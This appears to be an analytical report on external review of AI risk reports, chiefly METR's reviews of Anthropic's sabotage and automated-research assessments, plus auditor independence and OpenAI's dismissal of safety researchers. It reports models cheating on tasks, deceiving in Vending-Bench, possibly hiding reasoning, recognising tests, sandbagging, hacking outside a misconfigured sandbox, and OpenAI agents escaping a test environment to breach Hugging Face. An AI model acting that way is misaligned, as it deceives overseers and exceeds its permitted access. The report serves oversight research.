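These figures are more than twice the *BMJ* reviewers' 29%, but the comparison is loose. Many of the new errors were small, definite changes to the text, like a swapped digit or a reversed sign, which are easier for a machine that reads every line to catch. Results also depend heavily on the choice of system. Three leading models given the same instructions in Zubeldia and colleagues' tests differed by about 50 percentage points. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the best current systems may well find more.

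False alarms could cancel out some of the benefit. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave the systems papers without planted errors, most had false-positive rates below 10%. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and the systems that found the most errors also tended to make more comments for someone to read, up to 704 on ten papers.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. Criticisms from a reviewer based on GPT-5.2 met all three standards 60% of the time, against 48% for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised something that no human reviewer had. But the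 AI reviewers also made mistakes that the humans didn't, such as misunderstanding the methods of a subfield, losing track of long supplementary files and exaggerating minor problems.

In the AAAI conference's trial on real papers, Biswas and colleagues produced an AI review of all 22,977 papers in less than a day for under $1 each, with computing credits donated by OpenAI. In a survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews better than the human ones at finding technical errors. But 49% of the committee members who answered agreed that the AI had overlooked something a human reviewer would probably have caught, and only 14% said that it had changed their view of a paper.

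AI can also give human reviewers feedback on their reviews. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), a randomized study of 20,000 reviews at another conference, this feedback made reviews more specific and led to longer discussions with authors. The study measured review quality, so it is unclear whether the reviewers found more errors.

AI reviewers share blind spots too, probably more than humans do. By Kim and colleagues' measure, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of humans. In an experiment reported in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models judged the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The nine models were equivalent to about two independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which ten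 models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and choosing models from different families didn't remove the shared errors.

Running several models can still be worthwhile, because only one of them needs to catch a mistake. Litvak found that the best system caught 71 of the 100 errors and all the systems together caught 93. In the seven they all missed, Litvak had deleted something from the paper. For example, one paper was missing its statement of whether the researchers had reported everything they measured, and none of the systems flagged the omission.

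That is a serious weakness for reviewing system cards, since what a developer leaves out may be the most important part. AI tools are better suited to checking the arithmetic in a long risk report or finding places where the summary contradicts the results. If a reviewer uses Claude or ChatGPT for this, the company under review may have made the tool, so it would be sensible to use a rival's model as well.

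### From journals to safety documents

The *BMJ* detection rate is a poor guide to how many errors an organisation like METR would catch. Journal reviewers usually work unpaid, and in one of the training trials they spent about two hours on a paper. METR had about two months with Anthropic's 2025 pilot report and could question the company's staff. The extra time and access should help most with errors that are not visible in the finished document. An outside critic who reads a system card over a weekend is in much the same position as a journal reviewer, except that the critic can publish the result.

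Risk reports are long and cover several technical fields, so the extra time helps less than it seems to. The developer may also want to hide something, a problem that the planted-error trials didn't test.

The lesson about shared assumptions also applies to AI safety, perhaps more strongly than to medicine. The field is small, many of its members have worked together, and a developer often invites only one organisation to review a report. Five reviewers from that organisation will probably catch fewer errors than five independent ones. After the first specialist, a developer would probably gain more from a statistician, a security engineer or a critic who rejects the field's usual assumptions than from another similar specialist.

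Developers could also estimate how many errors their reviewers miss by putting deliberate mistakes in some drafts, including a few in the underlying data and a few omissions. Reviewers would agree to this in advance. The developer would reveal and correct the mistakes before publication, and both sides would learn which kinds the reviewers had missed.

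## What outside reviewers found in Anthropic's risk reports

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In each one, it accepted that the risk was low or very low but criticised how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. The reviews are probably the best evidence so far of what specialists can find in these documents and how often they need private access to find it.

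Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the first report in the series, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy might later impose. The policy now provides for regular risk reports but is vaguer about reviews. As thezvi noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic says only that it will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews from outside.

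### The pilot report, October 2025

Anthropic gave three general reasons for thinking Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through its own actions: it was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide what it was doing on them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations. Anthropic also considered nine ways sabotage might lead to disaster.

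METR received the unredacted report, sample data from Anthropic's tests of the model's tendencies, and the evidence Anthropic had used to place Opus 4 below an internal danger threshold for autonomy. It was also allowed to talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, about tests of an early version of the model. METR saw a draft of a concurrent review by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team as well. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote that internal review, which Anthropic published on the same day as METR's. Colleagues can't provide an independent check, but their doubts may help an outside reviewer decide what to examine.

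Near the start, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions on which its assessment would depend. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. The assumptions included these:

- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on the abilities under review.
- Training had not directly rewarded or punished the content of the model's reasoning, meaning the working it writes out before it answers.
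- Nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on a test at any stage of training, and Anthropic had looked for this.
- METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen internally.
- Anthropic knew of nothing else that a researcher would consider essential and that METR had not heard.

Reviewers can't settle any of these with expertise alone. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is reassuring only if nobody taught the model to do badly on it, and reviewers can't tell from the score whether anyone did.

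A company could give false answers, so METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read them so that anyone who knew better could object. METR also asked to interview employees who had not yet seen the answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal chat system and allowed METR to contact other staff privately. By publication, METR had managed only one interview, in which it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. This is weak evidence, because if one in five of the relevant employees had known that an answer was wrong, a single interview would have had an 80% chance of missing the problem. Readers can't check the answers either, because METR could not publish them.

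The checklist did lead to one important correction. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. It later published an account of this in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

Such pressure can teach a model to hide its thinking, which makes innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence of innocent intentions. METR found this problem by asking a question whose answer Anthropic had not properly checked, and could not have found it by reading the report more carefully.

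METR graded its criticisms by severity. Minor issues were very unlikely to change the main conclusion, significant issues cast real doubt on some claim but didn't change the conclusion, and critical issues would probably have changed it. METR reported no critical issues. An earlier version of the review contained 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version contains nine minor and three significant ones.

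The total therefore fell from 23 to 12, a net change of 11. The review probably removed more problems than that, because some of the final 12 were new. If four were new, for example, 15 of the original 23 had gone. Anthropic also dealt with some points that METR had raised in conversation or in other messages, which may never have entered either count. Outsiders can't work out the real number, since METR published only the final version.

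Two of the three significant issues concerned the tests of the model's tendencies. METR thought Opus 4 might have bad tendencies that it never wrote about in its reasoning. METR also thought Anthropic had underestimated evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model that recognises a test may behave better, and METR suspected that recognising one was too simple to need written reasoning. The third issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research or corrupting its training data.

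METR also made some minor criticisms. Anthropic had tested its auditing methods by deliberately training a model with a hidden flaw and asking auditors to find it, which they did. METR thought this showed little about whether auditors could find subtle or rare flaws, because the planted one was broad, common and easy to trigger. Anthropic had also cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 as a sign of its limited abilities. METR considered this barely evidence, since a capable model can also be easy to trick.

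METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities. Those were reasonable grounds in 2025, but they would become weaker with each more capable model.

### Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026

Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6 rested on four general claims and covered eight routes to disaster. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it had two major disagreements with the argument and was uncertain about one of the four claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

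One disagreement was again about evaluation awareness. Anthropic had argued that it largely avoided the problem by generating new test scenarios for each run. METR expected models to recognise even new scenarios as artificial. It thought the results meant little until Anthropic had investigated how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test and how this affected its behaviour.

METR also pointed to bad behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could handle, METR caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. On Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, Opus 4.6 had behaved deceptively, although it sometimes indicated that it thought it was in a game. None of these cases was close to a catastrophe, but METR worried that an assessment that missed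 them might also have missed worse ones.

METR's other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on the survey in which none of 16 staff thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR noticed in Anthropic's system card that three of the 16 had at first said this was likely, and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with them, and all five changed their answers to no. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR pointed out that the follow-up might have pressured them, and Anthropic had not described it in enough detail for anyone to judge.

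That discovery required only a comparison of two public documents, and METR made another in much the same way. Anthropic's 2025 report listed as a key assumption that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale. Another company might have weaker safeguards, so a model there could have more opportunities for sabotage. The list for Opus 4.6 omitted this assumption, and METR thought Anthropic should restore it.

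Private access changed other parts of the review. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and METR marked where the answers had changed its assessment. It dropped three issues and downgraded another, about whether some training tasks might teach a model to seek power. Anthropic had scanned the training tasks for this, and told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of them but that people had done a basic check of those.

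Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention when told to do so. In a private answer, Anthropic then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

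METR also read the five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, but they had little influence on its conclusions. It reached a similar view in 2025, when the only redactions that mattered to its assessment concerned the computing power used in training and the differences between two models. In both reviews, METR seems to have gained more from asking questions than from reading the redacted passages.

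Anthropic received METR's draft on February 25 and had revised its report by March 3. METR's original review listed eight significant and 15 minor issues. METR (2026) covers the revised report and leaves out two of the significant issues and six of the minor ones. For example, METR had wanted Anthropic to state more clearly, ideally in a testable form, what abilities a model would need for sabotage, and it dropped this complaint after the revision. Most of the dropped complaints were of this kind, which a developer can often resolve by explaining its reasoning better. The objection to the tests remained, and Anthropic would need new experiments to answer it.

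METR also said that it was more confident in the verdict because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic display of new abilities. This is sensible evidence, and anyone could have used it. But it isn't available before a release, when a review could do the most good, or for a model that a developer keeps for internal use. It is also better for detecting obvious failures than for detecting a model that behaves well until the stakes are high.

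### The section on automated research, May 2026

METR next reviewed the section of Anthropic's company-wide February report that rated the risk from automated research as very low. In its harshest verdict on an argument, METR found that the section did not adequately support this rating, and said it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had had only the section to rely on.

According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the section again relied mainly on the staff survey. METR criticised the survey's small sample, poor framing and coarse answer options. It added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this.

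A survey of 16 people can rule out very little. Suppose a fraction *p* of Anthropic's technical staff thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The chance that 16 randomly chosen staff would all say no is (1 − *p*)¹⁶, which is about 5% when *p* is 17%. So even a genuine result of zero out of 16 would be just about compatible with one in six of the staff holding that view.

Anthropic counted the missing survey answer as a no, but this barely affected the strength of the evidence, because the same formula gives a limit of 18% for 15 answers and 17% for 16. That mistake matters mainly as a sign of carelessness in a document about catastrophic risk. The five changed answers matter much more, because if Anthropic had reported people's first answers, the result would have been five yes answers out of 16, or 31%.

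METR still accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research by itself in the key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields. Some of this evidence had appeared only after Anthropic released the model. The evidence supports the conclusion about Opus 4.6 well enough, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could have justified that conclusion when it wrote the report.

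METR recommended a larger survey with more finely graded answers, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

### An incident found during preparation for a review

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed the three hacking incidents that Mowshowitz criticised. They happened during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic found the incidents with an AI-driven search of the test transcripts.

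Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company found a set that also had internet access and that the search had missed. The set included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic notified the affected organisations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published on August 31, had already described its plan to work with METR on an independent review of the incidents.

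Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, because it had to organize the material for someone else. METR had probably not yet seen the transcripts. A company that expects an outsider to read its records has a reason to check whether they are complete, regardless of how good the reviewer is.

The incident happened in January, the month before Anthropic published its report on Opus 4.6. METR reviewed that report in February and March, asked more than two dozen questions, and was somewhat reassured by the absence of major incidents since the model's release. The January incident doesn't contradict what METR wrote, because it happened during a test before the release. But it would have been relevant to a report on whether the model might take harmful actions by itself. Anthropic didn't know about the incident, so even full access to what the company knew would not have revealed it to METR.

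METR had touched on this problem in its first review. It advised Anthropic to put more effort into gathering incidents, documenting them and sharing them with reviewers if it wanted to use the absence of known incidents as evidence.

### The August 2026 report

By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from models acting against its intentions in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's report also lists as a limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, a point METR had pressed in both of its earlier reviews of sabotage risk. The report includes evaluations of Anthropic's automated monitoring, as METR had recommended in 2025, though Anthropic may have had its own reasons for including both.

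METR reviewed two sections with very different amounts of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. They began before Anthropic announced that some METR staff would get the employee-level access described in CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. After feedback from Anthropic, they made minor changes to wording and method but didn't change any conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz summarized that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

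The review of the automated-research section followed on November 5. For this one, METR had a private version of the report and extensive internal data, which it was using for a separate study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15, the last day the report covered, was low. But METR thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

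Anthropic had set the threshold at "a doubling of the pace of progress" from the rate before AI began to speed up the work. It thinks self-improving AI may start to become a problem at that point. In August it said its models had not reached the threshold, although it was less confident of this than before.

METR's two judgments are compatible because the threshold is meant to give early warning, so a company can cross it while the immediate risk is still low. But a developer that misses the warning loses some of the time it was meant to provide. METR was questioning one of Anthropic's official findings, whereas its previous review of automated research had mostly questioned the evidence for a conclusion METR shared.

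"Plausibly" is probably the right word, because a doubling is hard to measure. The result depends on which years count as the period before AI sped things up, how progress is measured, and how much of any increase comes from AI. METR's separate study estimated the recent rate at about twice the earlier one, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Some people at METR were more definite, including Ajeya Cotra, who wrote after reading the study that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

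Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied to METR's criticism the same day, saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands relative to its policy.

### What readers could find without access

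The public had the August report for almost three months before METR published its view of the threshold, and some readers noticed related problems. A post on the forum LessWrong, listed under *AI hallucinating misleading information*, pointed out that Anthropic's results showed its models' abilities improving faster over time, even though the company said that progress had not doubled. Progress can speed up without doubling, but the results are a good reason to ask how close the company was to doubling.

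Without Anthropic's internal data, an outsider could have suspected that the threshold was near but would have found it much harder to show. Mowshowitz wrote that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models. He thought this argument no longer worked once METR included Anthropic's unreleased models.

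ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-minded reading published a day after the report, picked out the main changes quickly. It noted the higher rating for misaligned behaviour and the fact that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had become too easy to be useful. It also described the rating for automated research as staying at "low", although Anthropic had called that risk "very low" in February. Fast readings of 186 pages are useful, but they need checking too.

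The disclosure about biological weapons drew the most alarm. For eleven months, until April 2026, the filters that block help with such weapons did not work on the platforms where Anthropic collects human feedback on its models. About 50,000 vetted contractors used these platforms, in 133 million conversations, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found 1,197 suspicious ones, 757 of them from its own teams, but no clear malicious use.

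Deep access to one part of a company won't reveal a failure in another part. Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February report, and no outside reader could have discovered the fault from that report. METR's review of it covered only automated research, and its two reviews of the August report didn't cover biological weapons either.

The findings can be sorted by what someone needed in order to make them:

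| Finding | Who made it | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| Five of 16 staff had first answered yes | METR | Two public documents |
| Anthropic had dropped an assumption from its argument | METR | Two public reports |
| The tests may mislead because models recognise them | METR | Knowledge of the field |
| Opus 4.6 cheated in more runs than Opus 4.5 | METR | Its own tests of both models |
| Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no | METR | Probably the survey responses |
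| Training may have put real pressure on the model's reasoning | Anthropic, after METR asked | Internal training records |
| A reported score was probably too high | Anthropic, which told METR | Internal knowledge of the experiment |
| There was a fourth break-in | Anthropic, while preparing for METR | Internal transcripts |
| The filters had been off for eleven months | Anthropic | Internal records |

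Public material was mostly enough to find weak reasoning. A well-informed outsider could have made METR's objection to the tests, which METR repeated in 2026 after reading the unredacted text. Redwood Research has made a similar objection. A patient outsider could also have found the changed survey answers without signing a nondisclosure agreement, though METR may have been more likely to find them because it spent weeks on the report.

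Finding false or missing facts required private material. Anthropic's staff found most of them, often after METR had asked a question or was about to see the records. A public critic can ask the same question about training pressure, but Anthropic has no obligation to investigate or reply. The most useful part of METR's access in the first two reviews may therefore have been Anthropic's promise to answer METR's questions.

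A developer could still knowingly omit facts. Mowshowitz could not rule this out in his thezvi review of the August report. Claude Mythos 5 was better placed to check because Anthropic gave it access to internal documents. Anthropic asked it to judge how honest the report was and published its answer.

According to iXBT, Mythos 5 called the report mostly candid but listed three problems. One section was more reassuring than the full record justified, a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly, and Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic said the criticism was fair.

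Nobody could have told from the published text that an important incident was missing. But Mythos 5 is hardly an independent reviewer, because Anthropic makes it and the August report assesses the risk it poses. An outside specialist with the same documents could have compared them with the draft and asked Anthropic to put the incident back before publication.

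## Can a reviewer chosen by the developer be independent?

Anthropic chose METR to review its risk reports, decided what METR could read, and can choose another reviewer next time. METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning in every review, so it evidently doesn't keep quiet to please the company. But a reviewer can go easy on a developer without being asked, and people who read only the finished review are unlikely to notice.

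### Why a reviewer might go easy

A reviewer that depends on a developer's fees may soften its findings to keep the work. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) give the example of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which earned millions consulting for Enron while checking its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Reuters reports that Anthropic is now working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as an evaluator. Any consultancy in that position would face the same temptation to overlook problems if its other business with the developer were worth more than the review.

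Money can also influence the tests themselves. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the contributing mathematicians didn't know this, and it became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Anyone reading o3's score would have wanted to know that OpenAI had access to most of the solutions, even if it didn't misuse them.

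A reviewer that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's cooperation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. METR lists 15 reports on what particular models can do, and it produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. If OpenAI or Anthropic stopped cooperating, METR could still test their public models, but it would lose access to the unreleased ones.

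A developer can also offer more access as a reward. SecureBio has been reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report with fairly limited access, and Anthropic told Reuters that it would consider expanding that access afterward. This gives SecureBio a reason not to offend Anthropic in the meantime, though Anthropic may only want to see how well SecureBio protects its secrets.

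People also move between developers and evaluators. A reviewer who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and one who used to work there may still own its shares. Koivula and Tlaie note that AI company employees usually have to wait before they can cash out their equity. Miles Brundage, the lead author of the frontier auditing proposal, was OpenAI's policy chief before he founded the auditing institute AVERI, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. Working at a developer teaches reviewers where to look for problems, and it doesn't necessarily make them lenient, since people who leave a company are sometimes its harshest critics.

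The influence of shared funders is harder to trace. METR's supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the UK AI Security Institute, which also tests models itself. If the same few donors support most of the evaluators in a field, organisations that look separate may all hesitate to contradict those donors' views. A donor may also own shares in a developer, and a rule against taking the developer's own money would not cover that. There is little public evidence that donors have changed the result of any AI evaluation, but *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns of "industry and ideological capture", and the risk of ideological capture applies to donors as much as to companies.

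A reviewer with no financial ties at all may still share the developer's blind spots, just as reviewers from one field share each other's. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) analyses this problem for AI tools that audit other AI systems, and the same arithmetic works for people. Suppose the developer misses a fault with probability *p*, the reviewer misses it with the same probability, and their misses have a correlation of ρ. The chance that both miss it is

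*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If the developer and the reviewer each miss 20% of faults and their misses are unrelated, 4% of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% get past both. Changing who pays the reviewer would not reduce this correlation.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on payment comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year experiment on environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there with high pollution potential had to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who measured its pollution in three seasons of the year and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

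The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict on paper. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

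Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator and all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new arrangement with four parts:

1. The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, and the plant had to use that one.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
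3. Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the re-checks.

Late in the second year the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants that still chose their own auditors. The auditors had reported only 7% of these plants as over the limit for airborne particles. The re-checks put the figure at 59%. An unusual number of the auditors' readings also fell just under the limit, where they would show that the plant complied without looking suspiciously good:

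| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to the re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, auditors the plants had chosen falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits, compared with about 5% for auditors the researchers had assigned. Several audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned them. The new arrangement therefore seems to have changed how the same firms behaved, rather than attracting more honest ones.

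The plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The worst polluters made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. This fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for plants far over the limits. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the plants.

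Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts together, so they can't say how much each one helped. Assigned auditors reported sharply higher pollution levels when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had a separate effect, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, re-checks give auditors little reason to be honest if plants can still replace them with someone more lenient next year.

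### What AI could copy from Gujarat

The central pool would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay into a fund, which would set the evaluator's fee before the work begins and pay enough for a proper evaluation.

Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had 34 to 42 audit firms during the experiment, all certified to do much the same job. Only a handful of organisations can assess, say, whether an AI model might evade its developer's monitoring, and a group that specialises in biological weapons can't take their place. An outside body could still choose the evaluator based on the necessary skills and security, and let the developer object to a candidate for a stated reason, such as work for a competitor.

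Re-checks would work well for automated tests. If the developer kept the tested version of the model available, a second team could rerun a random sample of the evaluator's tests on it with the same tools and settings. Re-checking an attempt to break a model's safeguards would be less conclusive, because the result depends on the tester's skill. If the second team breaks the safeguards and the first did not, the first may have been lenient or just less inventive.

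Paying for accuracy is the hardest of these measures to apply to AI. The colleges in Gujarat could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney with the same equipment, but nobody can measure the true risk of an AI catastrophe to check an evaluator's rating of "very low". A fund could pay evaluators for finding deliberately planted faults, or for accurate forecasts that can be checked within a year, such as how soon a model will pass a certain test. But evaluators might then neglect the parts of the job that are harder to score.

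Gujarat also had numerical limits and a regulator that could close a plant. An evaluator assigned to an AI developer and paid centrally might report more honestly, but the developer would have less reason to respond if nobody could penalise it. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. But the experiment shows that the usual arrangement, in which a company picks and pays its auditor, can fail badly even when auditors are accredited, rotated and at risk of being struck off.

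### METR's pilot with four companies

METR avoids the problem of fees by refusing AI companies' money, and it also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. It still saves money by using the companies' models for free.

The Gujarat auditors invented readings to keep their customers. METR has described a milder kind of dependence in its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way:

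- *Leaving.* Because a company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its non-public information, readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part for a while and left.
- *Redactions.* METR set a "relatively high bar" for contesting what the companies removed or anonymised. It mentioned a redaction explicitly only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting details that supported its main claims disappeared without a note.
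- *Unflattering claims.* METR sometimes left out a claim that would have made a company look bad, if the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.
- *Comparisons.* METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' abilities or safety.

The companies also saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

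METR stands by its claims and conclusions despite all this. It also said the companies had redacted nothing else important to those conclusions, apart from any exceptions noted in the report.

Leaving out claims that are both weak and irrelevant is good editing. But it is unclear whether METR would have dropped an equally weak claim that made a company look good. If it applied the stricter standard only to criticism, the report would be slightly too favorable to the companies, even if every sentence in it were true. Readers can't check this, because METR hasn't published the claims it dropped. The main conclusion is probably more reliable than the overall impression the report gives of each company, since METR says it kept what was relevant to the conclusion.

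METR deserves credit for volunteering this information, since an evaluator that cared only about pleasing companies would be unlikely to disclose it. But its account shows that refusing payment is not enough to make an evaluator independent. A commenter on METR's summary thought the evaluator needed the relationship more than the company needed the evaluation. That was probably true in early 2026, when a company could leave the pilot without anyone knowing. It may be less true now, because Anthropic and OpenAI publicly promised in September to bring evaluators inside, and either would attract attention if it dropped one.

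*Who Audits Whom* grades auditors by who controls them. It ranks an organisation paid by the audited company below one that someone else appoints and pays and that has enforceable access rights. METR falls between the two because donors pay it, but the developer invites it and can end its access. Enforceable access would probably make an evaluator like METR more independent than a change in who pays it would.

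### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also relies on employees who can explain the company's records and say what is missing from them. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of whether employees can do this without risking their jobs.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the attack, and Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was their main technical contact. About a month after METR published its findings, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

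Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She also said she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it.

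OpenAI says it did not fire anyone for raising safety concerns. Its research leaders wrote that the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, according to a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that they had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR declined to comment.

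According to a Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI began looking for a source after a news site published details on September 1 of a technique that its Astra model reportedly used. OpenAI's investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, of passing on the information. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the records of the Hugging Face attack, and it later hired him.

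OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to Greenblatt. He denies being the source of the leak, and the researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice.

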